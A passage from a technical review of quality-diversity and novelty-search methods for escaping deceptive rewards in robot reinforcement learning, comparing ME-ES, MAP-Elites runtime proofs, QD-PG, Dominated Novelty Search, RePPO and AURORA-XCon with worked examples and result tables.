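| Backs out farthest | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

All four averages are equal, so the mixture gives the ES no direction to move in. Real ranks would rarely cancel exactly, but the remaining signal would be weak. An equal mixture works well for the humanoid because it never has to retreat like this. Walking diagonally past the wall takes it to new positions and also earns forward reward.

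Alternating ME-ES avoids the cancellation because its novelty updates do not use return. Ten novelty updates can take the ant away from the goal and into the corridor, and the map then stores the new policy if its cell is empty. Later return updates may lead the ant straight back into the cul-de-sac, but they change only a copy of the stored policy, so the original stays in its cell and can be used for another attempt.

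NSRA-ES escaped by quickly shifting weight from reward to novelty in every run. In some runs it then found a policy with a high return, and the weight on reward rose again. In others that weight fell to zero and stayed there, so nothing directed the search towards the goal. This did little harm inside the maze, where novelty alone is enough. On open ground the same shift could leave the search wandering indefinitely, because only a new best return can raise the weight on reward again.

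The experiment doesn't show how much the map contributed. Alternating ME-ES did about as well as NSRA-ES, which has no map of stored policies, and Colas and colleagues did not test alternating updates without a map. Their results support separating the two aims when they conflict, but the case for storing hundreds of policies depends more on the argument about stepping stones than on this comparison. Each method also had only five runs, which is few, especially on open ground, where runs explored in different directions and scores varied widely.

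### When an archive provably helps

Bossek and Sudholt (2023), in *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, proved that MAP-Elites can escape some traps, though only on problems much simpler than continuous control. They studied strings of n bits, with one cell for each possible number of 1s. If the score depends only on the number of 1s, MAP-Elites finds the best string in O(n² log n) evaluations, however misleading the score is.

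On Liepins and Vose's deceptive three-bit function, a hill-climber at 000 is stuck. MAP-Elites can flip one bit and store the result, even though it scores lower, because the cell for strings with one 1 is empty. It can then do the same for two 1s, which score lower still, and from there reach 111, the best string.

The proof for longer strings works the same way. MAP-Elites stores at most n + 1 strings, so it picks the one required for the next step with a probability of at least 1/(n + 1). If that string contains i 1s, the chance of flipping one of them and no other bit is at least i/(en), where e is about 2.718. Adding up the waiting times for all the cells, in both directions, gives the bound. For 100 bits, the bound is fewer than 300,000 evaluations on average, compared with about 10³⁰ possible strings.

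This guarantee depends on the cells matching the problem. Bossek and Sudholt note that swapping the meaning of 0 and 1 at some positions invalidates the proof. Wider cells also slow the search. With two counts per cell, the time to fill the map can grow as n³, and with three counts as n⁴, even on the easy problem of maximising the number of 1s.

Deception can also occur inside a cell. For 100-bit strings, the cell for those with fifty 1s contains about 10²⁹ strings, and if the score is misleading among them, finding the best one could take exponential time. The robot equivalent would be a cell containing many gaits that all end at the same spot. MAP-Elites doesn't make a policy compete with policies that end up in other cells, but it still selects greedily by score within each cell.

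In *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, Qian, Xue and Wang (2024) compared MAP-Elites with an evolutionary algorithm that selects on score alone. Both could hold the same number of solutions and changed them in the same way. The only difference was that a new solution competed with the one in its cell in MAP-Elites, and with the worst solution overall in the other algorithm.

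One of their problems is set cover, which involves choosing sets from a collection to cover a list of items at the lowest total cost. In a version with 20 sets and 19 items, one set covers everything and costs 2²⁰, or about a million. Each of the other 19 sets covers one item and costs 1, so the best solution costs 19. A search that holds only the expensive set is trapped, because adding another set raises the cost, and removing the expensive one leaves items uncovered, which incurs an even larger penalty. To improve, the search would have to remove the expensive set and add all 19 others in a single step.

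MAP-Elites has a cell for each number of covered items and stores the lowest-cost selection it has found for each. It can therefore keep a selection that covers only five items, add a low-cost set to cover a sixth, and continue until it has covered them all. Qian and colleagues proved that, for set cover in general with fixed costs, MAP-Elites takes polynomial time to get within a factor of ln m + 1 of the lowest cost, where m is the number of items. On this family of problems, the score-only algorithm needs exponential time on average to improve on the high-cost set.

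Very rare runs can make an average running time exponential, and the proof relies on such runs. With 20 sets, the route into the trap that it analyses has a probability of roughly 10⁻²¹, and the average is large only because escaping then takes about 10²⁶ attempts. On this problem, though, ordinary runs probably get trapped too. About half of all random selections include the expensive set, and these beat nearly every selection without it, so the algorithm would soon discard the partial solutions it needs.

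Their other result concerns problems with diminishing returns, such as choosing k sets to cover as many items as possible. MAP-Elites is guaranteed to reach about 63% of the best score within on the order of n²(log n + k) evaluations. On one instance, the score-only algorithm needs exponential time on average to get much above half the best score.

Dang, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms for a Classical Path Planning Problem*, extended the theory to finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Each pair has its own cell, and the goal is to solve every cell. The first part of a shortest route is also a shortest route, so a route stored in one cell can be extended to solve another. MAP-Elites solves the whole problem in polynomial time, and joining stored routes speeds it up. The study aimed to understand MAP-Elites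 rather than to beat standard algorithms, which already solve this problem efficiently.

None of these proofs applies directly to a humanoid. In the bit-string problems, scores have no noise, and a single flip has a known minimum probability of reaching a neighbouring cell. No such minimum is known when a change affects 100,000 network weights, and the change may make the robot fall over. In the problems with diminishing returns, some single addition is also guaranteed to help, whereas a robot facing a wall may need many coordinated changes before anything improves. The proofs still show that competition within cells is enough to escape some traps without rewarding novelty, provided that small changes can reach the next cell.

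### Competition without a grid

Someone has to set a grid's limits in advance, and the grid may reserve cells for places that no robot can reach. *Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) replaces the cells with a competition rule. Each policy's score is its average distance, in behaviour, to the k nearest policies that have a higher return. If no policy has a higher return, the score is infinite. The method then fills the archive with the highest-scoring policies.

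The first four policies from the grid example show the effect. With k = 3, or fewer if there are not three better policies, the scores are:

| Policy | Final position | Return | Average distance to better policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, at the wall | (5, 0.2) | 5.0 | Infinite |
| 3, beside the enclosure | (2, 3) | 2.0 | 4.10 |
| 1, falls near the start | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 4.05 |
| 4, also near the wall | (4.8, 0) | 4.8 | 0.28 |

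If the archive has room for only three policies, it drops policy 4, which has the second-highest return but adds almost nothing beyond policy 2. It keeps the stepping stone beside the enclosure, as the grid did.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues compared Dominated Novelty Search with MAP-Elites, running ten seeds per task. On two of the tasks, an ant among blocks and a wheeled robot in a deceptive maze, Dominated Novelty Search found a wider range of behaviours, with a higher sum of returns. The researchers did not report the best single return, which is the measure that matters for escaping a trap. The ant task rewarded only low energy use, so its blocks limited where the ant could go but did not make the reward deceptive in the way that Ant-Trap's is.

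Coiffard and colleagues come closer to a direct test. Their methods, based on the AURORA algorithm, learn behaviour descriptors from recorded movements and use a competition rule inspired by Dominated Novelty Search. They ran 20 seeds per method on the QDax version of Ant-Maze and measured the final distance to the goal. These scores are not comparable with the −27 in the original maze.

| Method | Median score | Interquartile range |
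|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm, return only | −15.82 | 0.10 |
| TD3 | −15.87 | 0.02 |
| MAP-Elites with policy gradients, position as descriptor | −3.83 | 4.84 |
| AURORA with policy gradients | −4.52 | 2.79 |
| AURORA with policy gradients and two additions | −3.16 | 3.84 |

The return-only methods clearly got trapped and the three QD methods escaped, but the differences among the QD methods are small compared with the spread between runs. AURORA and MAP-Elites differ in both descriptor and competition rule, so the results don't show what the new rule contributed. They do show that an ordinary grid can do well in a deceptive maze when its cells record position.

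*Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) tested the new rule in three two-player games. The rule produced significantly more diverse strategies for some of the players, but significantly weaker ones in Pong and for the evaders in a pursuit game.

Attempts to improve the rule have had little success so far. In *From Admission to Retention*, Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) tested modified versions on a robot arm, an ant and a two-legged walker, none of which had a deceptive reward. Adding a second measure of crowding to the ranking lowered the sum of returns on all three. On the ant, strongly favouring parents with high returns cut coverage of the behaviour space from nearly all of it to about half, while the best return hardly changed. That bias could do more harm in a trap task, because the policies it neglects would include the stepping stones.

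## Separate policy gradients for return and for diversity

ME-ES uses separate updates for return and novelty, but each update takes 10,000 episodes because an evolution strategy gets only one score per episode. Policy gradient methods learn from every step, so they might make the same two kinds of update with far less simulation. However, they need a reward at every step, and novelty as defined so far describes a whole episode.

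### Explore first, learn afterwards

One way round this is to explore with an evolutionary method and bring in policy gradients only afterwards. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *GEP-PG*, tried this two years before Colas led the work on ME-ES. Their first phase is a *goal exploration process*. It runs a few random policies, records the outcome of each, and then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random point in the space of outcomes (in effect a behaviour space) and treat it as the goal.
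2. Find the recorded policy whose outcome is closest to that goal.
3. Add a little noise to a copy of its parameters and run it for an episode.
4. Record the new policy and its outcome.

These goals are unrelated to the task's goal, and the reward does not influence the search. A random goal often lies beyond everything the search has reached, in which case step 2 picks a policy from the edge of the explored region. The search therefore spreads outwards, much as novelty search does, but without calculating novelty.

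The second phase uses DDPG, the predecessor of TD3. DDPG learns from a replay buffer, a store of past steps that can come from any policy. Colas and colleagues loaded the buffer with the steps and rewards from the first phase, then trained a new policy and critic.

The method was tested on Continuous Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough momentum to climb out. Reaching the hilltop earns 100 points, and each step subtracts 0.1a², where a is the acceleration, between −1 and 1. A car that reaches the top after 150 steps at full acceleration scores 85. If it accelerates just as hard for 150 steps but stops accelerating without reaching the top, it scores −15, and if it never accelerates, it scores 0. Until the car has reached the top, it can raise its return only by accelerating less.

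Colas and colleagues ran 1,000 trials of each method and counted the steps before the car first reached the top. Goal exploration took 3,875 steps on average with a two-parameter policy and 3,773 with a neural network of over 4,000 parameters. DDPG reached the top within 50,000 steps in only 22% of trials with noise in its actions and in 42% with noise in its parameters.

Goal exploration began with five random policies, which could use up to 5,000 steps, so it often succeeded before it had set any goals. Random guessing therefore worked better than following the reward. The task shows deception clearly, but it is an easy test of exploration. Random guessing would be much less likely to get a humanoid round an enclosure, because the humanoid first has to learn to walk.

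GEP-PG, which hands over from goal exploration to DDPG, did slightly better on this task than DDPG alone but not as well as goal exploration alone. Goal exploration keeps every good policy it finds, while DDPG's unstable training can lose them. Some of the failures may also have been deadlocks of the kind that Matheron and colleagues later described, where DDPG stays stuck even with rewarded steps in its buffer.

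GEP-PG beat both of its components only on Half-Cheetah, the one task without a trap, in which a two-legged robot runs in a vertical plane. Over 20 seeds, the best policies averaged 6,118 for GEP-PG, 5,445 for DDPG with the same parameter noise, and 2,140 for goal exploration. The number of exploratory episodes hardly mattered, but buffers with higher returns and more varied outcomes led to better final policies.

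### A return gradient inside MAP-Elites

GEP-PG switches from exploring to learning only once. Policy Gradient Assisted MAP-Elites (PGA-MAP-Elites), which Nilsson and Cully introduced in 2021, does both throughout. It keeps a MAP-Elites grid and adds a replay buffer that holds the steps of every policy it runs. As Pierrot and colleagues describe it, each round copies a batch of policies from the grid and changes them in one of two ways:

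- Half of the copies follow a policy gradient towards higher return, which comes from a TD3 critic.
- The other half undergo random variation, which adds noise to the parameters and shifts them along the line towards those of another stored policy.

The new policies then compete for cells as usual. The algorithm also trains a separate "greedy" policy alongside the critic and never discards it, even when a stored policy with similar behaviour has a higher return.

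In PGA-MAP-Elites, only the random variation is meant to find new behaviour, and this half of the search is likely to be slow in a large network. Pierrot and colleagues replaced it with a second gradient in QD-PG.

### A diversity reward for every step

Pierrot and colleagues measure the diversity of a set of policies by taking the distance from each policy's behaviour descriptor to its nearest neighbour's and adding up these distances. A small change to policy 1 affects only some of them: the distance to its own nearest neighbour, and the distances to any policies that have policy 1 as theirs. The gradient of diversity is therefore the gradient of

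n(θ₁) = Σ ‖b(θ₁) − b(θⱼ)‖

where the sum runs over those policies j.

This is still one number per episode. To spread it over the steps, they introduce a *state descriptor* ψ(s), which for the ant is its position at that moment, and set the condition

n(θ₁) = E[ Σ n(sₜ) ]

The sum runs over the states that policy 1 visits in an episode, and n(s) adds up the distances from ψ(s) to the states that the other policies j visit. If the condition holds, n(sₜ) can replace the task reward in any policy gradient method, and a policy that maximises it also makes the set more diverse. Exact equality is hard to achieve, but Pierrot and colleagues argue that a positive correlation between the two sides is enough.

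The algorithm uses a simpler diversity reward, which is a state's average distance to the 10 nearest positions in an archive of visited positions. For example, if the archive contains positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 metres along a corridor and the reward uses three neighbours instead of 10, an ant earns 1 point per step at 3 metres, 2 at 4 metres and 4 at 6 metres. The reward keeps rising beyond the explored part of the corridor, so the critic can learn a gradient that leads the policy outwards.

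The simplified reward can diverge from what the grid measures. An ant that runs down an unexplored corridor and back earns a lot of diversity reward, but it finishes where many others have finished. But in a maze, an ant that goes somewhere new will often end the episode there, so the two measures probably correlate well enough.

The archive holds up to 10,000 positions and skips any too close to those already stored. When it is full, it drops the oldest, so a place that no ant has visited for a long time can count as novel again. Because the archive keeps changing, QD-PG recalculates the diversity reward whenever it draws a step from the replay buffer.

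### Two critics for the whole population

On the ant tasks, each round of QD-PG works as follows:

1. Pick ten policies at random from the grid and copy them.
2. Assign half of the copies to return and half to diversity, at random.
3. Update each copy with TD3, using the critic for its assigned aim, and train that critic at the same time.
4. Run each copy for one episode. Add its steps to the replay buffer, its positions to the state archive, and the policy itself to the grid if it wins a cell.

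This is a decoupled search, like alternating ME-ES.

All the policies share the same two critics, one for return and one for diversity. Each critic is a pair of networks, as is standard in TD3. Pierrot and colleagues also tried giving each policy its own diversity critic, but this failed. The algorithm may not pick a stored policy again for many rounds, and by then the policy's own critic would reflect an outdated archive. Shared critics also learn faster because they use every policy's experience.

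PGA-MAP-Elites trains its critic with the greedy policy, which may be stuck in the trap and so distort the critic's predictions. QD-PG avoids this by training its critics with the whole population. But data from many different policies can destabilise the critics, so Pierrot and colleagues kept the grid small. On the ant tasks, the grid had 7 by 7 cells and stored at most 49 policies.

### What each component contributed

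Pierrot and colleagues compared QD-PG with PGA-MAP-Elites and with three reduced versions of QD-PG, all of which kept the grid. The scores are medians of five runs.

| Method | How it changes policies | Point-Maze | Ant-Maze | Ant-Trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QD-PG | Return gradient or diversity gradient | −24 | −1 | 1,540 |
| Summed rewards | One gradient for return plus diversity | −24 | −33 | 1,013 |
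| Diversity only | Diversity gradient | −36 | −59 | 1,014 |
| Return only | Return gradient | −128 | −59 | 1,139 |
| PGA-MAP-Elites | Return gradient or random variation | −126 | −18 | 1,455 |

The results are clearest in Point-Maze. All three versions with a diversity gradient found the exit, but the return-only version got stuck despite its grid, as return-only ME-ES had in the larger tasks. The diversity-only version scored lower because it had no incentive to take a short route. The summed version did as well as QD-PG, so adding the two rewards isn't always harmful.

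In Ant-Trap, only QD-PG (1,540) and PGA-MAP-Elites (1,455) scored well above the range for stuck ants. Random variation, combined with the return gradient and an archive, was nearly as effective as the diversity gradient. If the standard ant's reward applies, these scores mean that the ants ran at least 27 and 23 metres respectively. The detour is short, and the reward starts rising again as soon as the ant has passed the box. Random variation therefore only has to produce an ant that veers far enough to one side, and the return gradient can then improve it.

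The mazes need a longer series of turns, and random variation did worse there. PGA-MAP-Elites was no better than SAC in Point-Maze. In Ant-Maze, its median of −18 was better than the −26 or −27 of a trapped ant but short of the −10 that counts as solving the maze. The budget may explain part of the difference, since the million steps allowed in Point-Maze are enough for only about 5,000 full episodes, while the Ant-Trap budget is enough for about 100,000. Random variation can work in a maze, since MAP-Elites with policy gradients got well past the dead end in Coiffard and colleagues' tests on the smaller QDax version.

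The other Ant-Maze results provide little evidence about deception. The return-only and diversity-only versions both scored −59, so their ants made almost no progress from the starting point, while plain TD3 reached −35. Pierrot and colleagues report that QD-PG itself sometimes struggled to start learning on this task.

The spread of QD-PG's scores shows that problem. The median ant came within 1 unit of the goal, but the published spread around the median is 7. Scores can't exceed 0, so almost all of this spread must be below the median. If 7 is the average distance of the two quartiles from the median, the lower quartile is about −14, and two of the five runs did not solve the maze.

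### Why summed rewards can fail

Pierrot and colleagues write that the version that summed the two rewards solved Ant-Maze with more samples, but its published median of −33 is worse than the score of a trapped ant. They suggest that the gradients from the two rewards conflicted and cancelled out.

A calculation supports this explanation for Ant-Maze. The task reward is minus the distance to the goal, and the diversity reward is an average distance to recorded positions. If an ant in the cul-de-sac moves one unit directly away from the goal, the task reward falls by 1. The diversity reward can rise by at most 1, because moving one unit can't increase the ant's distance to any recorded position by more than that. With equal weights, retreating therefore never increases the immediate combined reward. NSR-ES had a similar problem with ranks in the same maze.

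In Ant-Trap, the diversity reward seems more likely to have swamped the task reward. Assuming a survival bonus of one point per step, QD-PG's successful ants earned only about half a point per step beyond it. An ant several metres from any recorded position would earn several points of diversity reward per step. The summed version's median of 1,013 was almost identical to the diversity-only version's 1,014, as one would expect if the diversity reward dominated.

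Both explanations depend on how the two rewards are weighted. The experiment does not rule out that a carefully tuned sum, or one with an adaptive weight like that of NSRA-ES, could solve the ant tasks. Separate updates avoid having to find such a weight, but someone still has to choose how many updates each aim gets.

### A saving of more than two hundredfold

Pierrot and colleagues also compared the number of simulation steps that QD-PG and the evolution strategies needed to reach the goal in Ant-Maze.

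| Method | Final score | Steps to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| QD-PG | −1 | 84 million |
| NSRA-ES | −2 | 21 billion |
| ME-ES | −5 | 24 billion |
| NSR-ES | −26 | Did not reach it |

ME-ES needed 286 times as many steps as QD-PG. The experiments each took about two days, but QD-PG ran on 10 processor cores and the evolution strategies ran on 1,000.

At 3,000 steps per episode, 24 billion steps is 8 million episodes, enough for about 800 ES updates. QD-PG's 84 million steps is 28,000 episodes, enough for fewer than three ES updates. According to its pseudocode, however, QD-PG makes about one gradient update per simulated step on the ant tasks, so it would have made tens of millions of small updates in those 84 million steps.

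QD-PG can learn from so few episodes for three reasons. First, its replay buffer lets it use the same step many times. Second, every step has its own return and diversity rewards, so a single Ant-Maze episode supplies 3,000 training examples, while an ES gets only one. Third, QD-PG can calculate exactly how each network parameter affects the robot's actions, so it only has to estimate how the actions affect the return. An ES has to estimate the whole effect of the parameters on the return by trial and error.

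The comparison covers one maze and five seeds. QD-PG also used 84 million of its 100 million budgeted steps, so a slightly slower run would not have finished. On a task where learning starts slowly, a larger budget might considerably change QD-PG's success rate.

QD-PG also produces a collection of policies that may be useful for other goals. After training on Ant-Maze, Pierrot and colleagues moved the goal to 100 random places and allowed 20 trials of stored policies for each one. The best policy found came within 10 units of the new goal on average, with no retraining. In Ant-Trap, the final collection included five policies with returns within 10% of the best, which typically differed in gait and route around the trap.

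### When a single state reveals too little

QD-PG needs a state descriptor that matches the behaviour descriptor. One is easy to find when behaviour is described by position, but Pierrot and colleagues could not find a good match for the locomotion tasks on which Nilsson and Cully had tested PGA-MAP-Elites. In those tasks, the behaviour descriptor is the share of time each foot spends on the ground.

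The likely reason is that a single state shows only which feet are on the ground at that moment. A four-legged robot has just 16 such combinations, so the state archive would soon contain all of them. The diversity reward would be close to zero for every state, even in a gait that no policy had yet produced. Pierrot and colleagues suggest keeping some random variation alongside the diversity gradient for such cases.

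### Critics that know the intended behaviour

Updates from a critic trained only on return can change the behaviour that made a policy worth storing. For instance, an ant beside the enclosure may receive updates that lead it back to the wall. One response is to give the critic each policy's intended behaviour as an input.

DCRL-MAP-Elites, which Faldor and colleagues published in 2025, gives the critic a target behaviour descriptor as an input. It also trains a single policy to produce the behaviour that a given descriptor specifies. In *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran a version that creates 256 new policies per round. Half come from random variation, a quarter from gradients towards a target behaviour, and a quarter from specialised copies of the single policy.

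Hedayatian and colleagues compared methods on four ordinary locomotion tasks, with foot contact as the descriptor. DCRL-MAP-Elites did well on Half-Cheetah, but its best ant scored only 1,335, compared with 4,339 for the best of 32 independently trained PPO policies. In several methods' archives, the researchers found many ants that stood almost still and filled different cells by lifting different legs. These results don't show whether a critic that receives the target behaviour as an input helps a robot escape from a trap.

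### A private critic for each policy

In *Structure-Conditioned Actor-Critic Branches for Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, Zuo, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead gave each policy its own critic. Their method, SV-QD-RL, stores branches, each consisting of a policy, a mask that switches off some of the policy's hidden units, a critic, and a replay memory. Different masks restrict the policies to different sets of possible behaviours, and each critic learns mainly from its own branch's data.

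The archive accepts a branch if it has a better overall score than its nearest neighbour, or if it differs enough from that neighbour in behaviour, in how many units its mask switches off, or in what its critic predicts. A policy that does not yet behave unusually can therefore survive because it is learning in an unusual way.

In an ablation on Hopper, a one-legged robot, replacing the private critics with a shared one cut the average return of the stored policies from 1,719 to 429. Pierrot and colleagues found that private critics failed in QD-PG, but those critics predicted diversity, which changes whenever the archive does. The critics in SV-QD-RL predict return, which stays the same for a given behaviour however long the branch has been in storage.

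Zuo and colleagues tested SV-QD-RL only on ordinary locomotion tasks (Hopper, Half-Cheetah, a two-legged walker and the ant). It had the highest best return on all four, but some of the baseline figures may be wrong. PGA-MAP-Elites is listed with the same best return (2,574.1) and the same spread (141.47) for both Half-Cheetah and the walker. Two different robots are very unlikely to produce identical figures, so at least one of the entries is probably a copying error.

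### Repulsion instead of an archive

The newest method in this line, Repulsive Population Policy Optimization (RePPO, October 2026), drops the archive. It trains a small group of policies with PPO and pushes them apart when their behaviours overlap.

*Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) compares each solution to a lamp in the behaviour space. Better solutions shine more brightly, and each lamp's light fades smoothly with distance. The Soft QD score is the total brightness over the space, counting only the strongest light at each point. As the lamps' reach shrinks to zero, this score approaches the usual QD score for a fine grid, which adds up the quality of the best solution in each cell.

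That total is hard to calculate, so Hedayatian and Nikolaidis maximise a lower bound. Without a constant factor, it is

S = Σ fᵢ − Σ √(fᵢ fⱼ) · exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖²/ℓ²)

The first sum adds up the quality f of every solution. The second subtracts a penalty for each pair of solutions, which is largest when both are good and their descriptors b are close together. The length ℓ sets how far the penalty reaches in descriptor space. The experiments covered a mathematical test function and image generation, but no control tasks. The algorithm requires both the quality and the descriptor to be differentiable.

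A robot simulator usually provides no such derivatives, but policy gradients can estimate them. Hedayatian and colleagues assume that a behaviour descriptor is the expected sum of signals m(s, a) from the individual steps, such as whether each foot is touching the ground. They prove that policy k can then follow the gradient of S by maximising the shaped reward

r̃ₖ(s, a) = Wₖ · r(s, a) + cₖ · m(s, a)

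where r is the task reward. The two coefficients are sums over the other policies i:

Wₖ = 1 − ½ Σ √(fᵢ/fₖ) · exp(−‖bₖ − bᵢ‖²/ℓ²)

cₖ = Σ (2√(fₖ fᵢ)/ℓ²) · exp(−‖bₖ − bᵢ‖²/ℓ²) · (bₖ − bᵢ)

The vector cₖ points away from nearby policies. If policy k already keeps its left foot on the ground more than its neighbours do, it earns a bonus for every further timestep with that foot down. This suits the foot-contact tasks that QD-PG couldn't handle, because a policy is rewarded for moving its total foot contact away from the others', even if no single state is new.

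For three equally good policies with identical behaviour, the coefficient Wₖ is zero, so the objective doesn't reward any of them for doing the task. For 32 such policies it is −14.5, so the objective rewards each one for doing the task badly. When Hedayatian and colleagues used the exact formula on the Humanoid task, training collapsed in all three runs, and the best policy averaged 282 instead of 8,336.

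RePPO therefore fixes Wₖ at 1. It also puts the signals for return and for each part of the descriptor on a common scale, then limits the total weight on diversity. These changes prevent the diversity term from outweighing the return, which may be what happened to QD-PG's summed version in Ant-Trap. But RePPO still combines return and diversity in a single update, so their signals could cancel out in a dead end, as they seem to have done in Ant-Maze.

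The lack of an archive may also make traps harder to escape. The repulsion depends only on where the other policies are now, so a policy can return to a dead end that the group has already explored and left. If the return gradient pulls a policy back from a promising detour, there is no saved copy to restart from.

Hedayatian and colleagues tested RePPO mainly on the ordinary ant, Half-Cheetah, humanoid and walker tasks, and did not include a robot trap task. They used about two billion steps in total across 32 policies. On the humanoid, the final group contained the equivalent of 6.4 distinct behaviours, compared with 1.3 for policies that PPO trained independently. The best humanoid policy scored 8,190 with repulsion and 8,601 without. Repulsion did not clearly improve the best return on any of the four tasks, which is unsurprising where the reward already leads to good policies.

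RePPO could run on Ant-Trap or the humanoid task with an enclosure if the descriptor were the robot's final position. That position is the starting position plus the sum of the robot's movements, so the descriptor would have the required form.

The experiment that comes closest to testing deception uses Seaquest, the submarine game in which Conti and colleagues' evolution strategy never learned to surface for air. Hedayatian and colleagues trained groups of eight policies on it, with the submarine's depth and horizontal position as the descriptor. The independent PPO policies all patrolled near the sea floor, with an average best score of 1,907. Repulsion pushed some policies towards the surface, and in four of the five runs the best policy operated just below it. The average best score rose to 3,382. However, Seaquest has a small set of discrete actions, so a policy could try a different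 depth without first learning a skill like walking.

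## How behaviour is described and compared

In Seaquest, repulsion could push policies towards the surface because the descriptor included the submarine's depth. If the descriptor had been the number of shots fired, the eight policies could have differed widely by that measure while all staying near the sea floor. Novelty search and quality-diversity methods depend on their descriptors in the same way, and a descriptor that helps policies escape one trap may be useless in another.

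Two ants with the same gait start in front of an enclosure. One walks straight in, gets trapped at the back wall and earns 5. The other veers right, stops beside the enclosure and earns 2. If each cell of a MAP-Elites grid covers a range of final positions, the grid keeps both policies, and a descendant of the second may walk past the wall. If each cell covers a range of foot contact instead, both policies fall in the same cell, and the grid keeps only the trapped one because it earns more.

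A foot-contact grid may by accident produce a policy that escapes the trap, since some gaits pull to one side. But the grid keeps that policy only for its footwork, so a policy with similar footwork that walks straight ahead and currently gets more reward would replace it.

### Does final position give the answer away?

Researchers describe behaviour by final position because they can see the trap and know that the solution lies elsewhere. This choice gives the search method a hint that TD3 and SAC don't get, so a sceptic could say that comparisons on trap tasks measure the value of the hint more than that of the search method.

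The hint reduces the behaviour of a network with 100,000 parameters to the two numbers that matter, but it is far from a solution. It doesn't specify a direction, and a humanoid still has to learn to walk before it can reach anywhere new.

Work on simpler mazes suggests that the hint is valuable. *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity* made the alignment between descriptor and quality a subject of study, and *An Extended Study Of Quality Diversity Algorithms* reports that QD methods with an unaligned descriptor could not find the best solutions when the maze was deceptive enough. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Searching For Quality Diversity When Diversity Is Unaligned With Quality*, proposed driving the search with several descriptors at once. One descriptor can then describe the variety the user wants while another helps the search get through the maze, assuming someone knows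 which descriptor will help.

Coiffard and colleagues tested the objection more directly by removing position from the descriptor. They ran MAP-Elites with three different descriptors in Kheperax, their maze for a wheeled robot with laser range finders and bumpers, using 20 seeds and one million evaluations for each descriptor.

| Descriptor | Result |
|---|---|
| Final x and y position | Solved the maze within 200,000 evaluations |
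| Average reading of each laser | Solved it after about 900,000 |
| Share of time each bumper touched a wall | Ineffective |

The laser result shows that MAP-Elites can solve this maze without a record of position, but with four or five times the search effort. Average laser readings probably work because they depend on where the robot has been. A robot in a narrow dead end gets shorter readings than one in an open area. Bumper contact indicates much less about where the robot has been, since a robot that never leaves the start and one that drives to the goal may both touch nothing.

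Some of the advantage of position-based search comes from choosing position as the behaviour descriptor, and a badly chosen descriptor can remove the advantage altogether.

### Learning the descriptor from recordings

Position is an obvious candidate for describing behaviour in a maze, but for a robot hand it is harder to say which differences matter. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) identifies the choice of success condition, return and descriptor as the main difficulty in designing a quality-diversity search. That choice normally takes an expert, so the method samples many candidate returns and descriptors instead.

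AURORA, which Grillotti and Cully presented in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021), learns a descriptor from the robot's own sensor data. In the version that Coiffard and colleagues used, it works as follows:

1. Run each policy and record its sensor readings at regular moments. In Ant-Maze, 100 moments with 29 readings each give 2,900 numbers.
2. Train an autoencoder on the recordings. One half of this network, the encoder, compresses a recording into ten numbers, and the other half tries to reconstruct the recording from them.
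3. Use the ten numbers as the behaviour descriptor in a competition rule modelled on Dominated Novelty Search.
4. Retrain the encoder from time to time, and recalculate the descriptor of every stored policy.

Chalumeau and colleagues combined AURORA with the policy gradients of PGA-MAP-Elites to make PGA-AURORA. They reported that using AURORA's learned descriptors instead of the hand-chosen descriptors of MAP-Elites reduced performance very little.

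Coiffard and colleagues saw two weaknesses in AURORA as a way of finding a single good policy. The encoder learns to reconstruct recordings, so it may devote much of the descriptor to differences unrelated to return. It also learns first from early policies, which are mostly poor and similar to one another. When a very different policy appears later, the encoder may place it in a small region of the behaviour space, where it has to compete with policies it does not resemble.

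Their method, AURORA-XCon, makes one change for each weakness. It replaces the reconstruction error with a *triplet loss*, a form of contrastive learning. For each stored policy a (the anchor), the method draws two others at random. The one whose return is closer to the anchor's becomes the positive example p, and the other becomes the negative example n. Training then minimises

L = Σ max( d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m, 0 )

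where d is the distance between two descriptors. The margin m depends on the smallest distance between any two policies in the archive. Suppose m is 0.5, the positive example is 1.0 away from the anchor and the negative one is 1.2 away. The loss is 0.3, and training pulls the first closer and pushes the second away until the gap between them reaches 0.5. Policies with similar returns therefore end up close together, although the encoder never receives the returns as input.

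The other change is periodic extinction. After every 50 rounds, AURORA-XCon deletes a random 95% of the archive but keeps the policy with the highest return. With 512 evaluations per round, this happens 39 times in a million evaluations. After each extinction, the encoder trains on a fresh set of policies. Extinction may also favour policies whose mutated offspring behave in many different ways, because their descendants can refill the archive fastest.

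An extinction deletes most of the archive, and may delete every stepping stone out of a dead end. If 20 of the 1,024 stored policies are such stepping stones, there is about a 36% chance that none survives a given extinction. The results suggest that the benefits outweigh this risk, at least in mazes.

### How the learned descriptors performed

The table gives the median across runs of each run's best return, with the interquartile range in brackets. The Ant-Maze scores (the negative of the final distance to the goal) are the ones given earlier, with JEDi added.

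| Method | Descriptor | Ant-Maze | Walker | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | None | −15.82 (0.10) | 1,345 (139) | 4,722 (675) |
| TD3 | None | −15.87 (0.02) | 3,275 (3,284) | 5,037 (1,726) |
| JEDi | Hand-chosen | −11.21 (11.17) | 1,226 (76) | 4,977 (262) |
| PGA-MAP-Elites | Hand-chosen | −3.83 (4.84) | 3,809 (1,639) | 6,713 (211) |
| PGA-AURORA | Learned | −4.52 (2.79) | 2,532 (800) | 6,531 (341) |
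| PGA-AURORA-XCon | Learned | −3.16 (3.84) | 5,115 (2,813) | 6,951 (192) |

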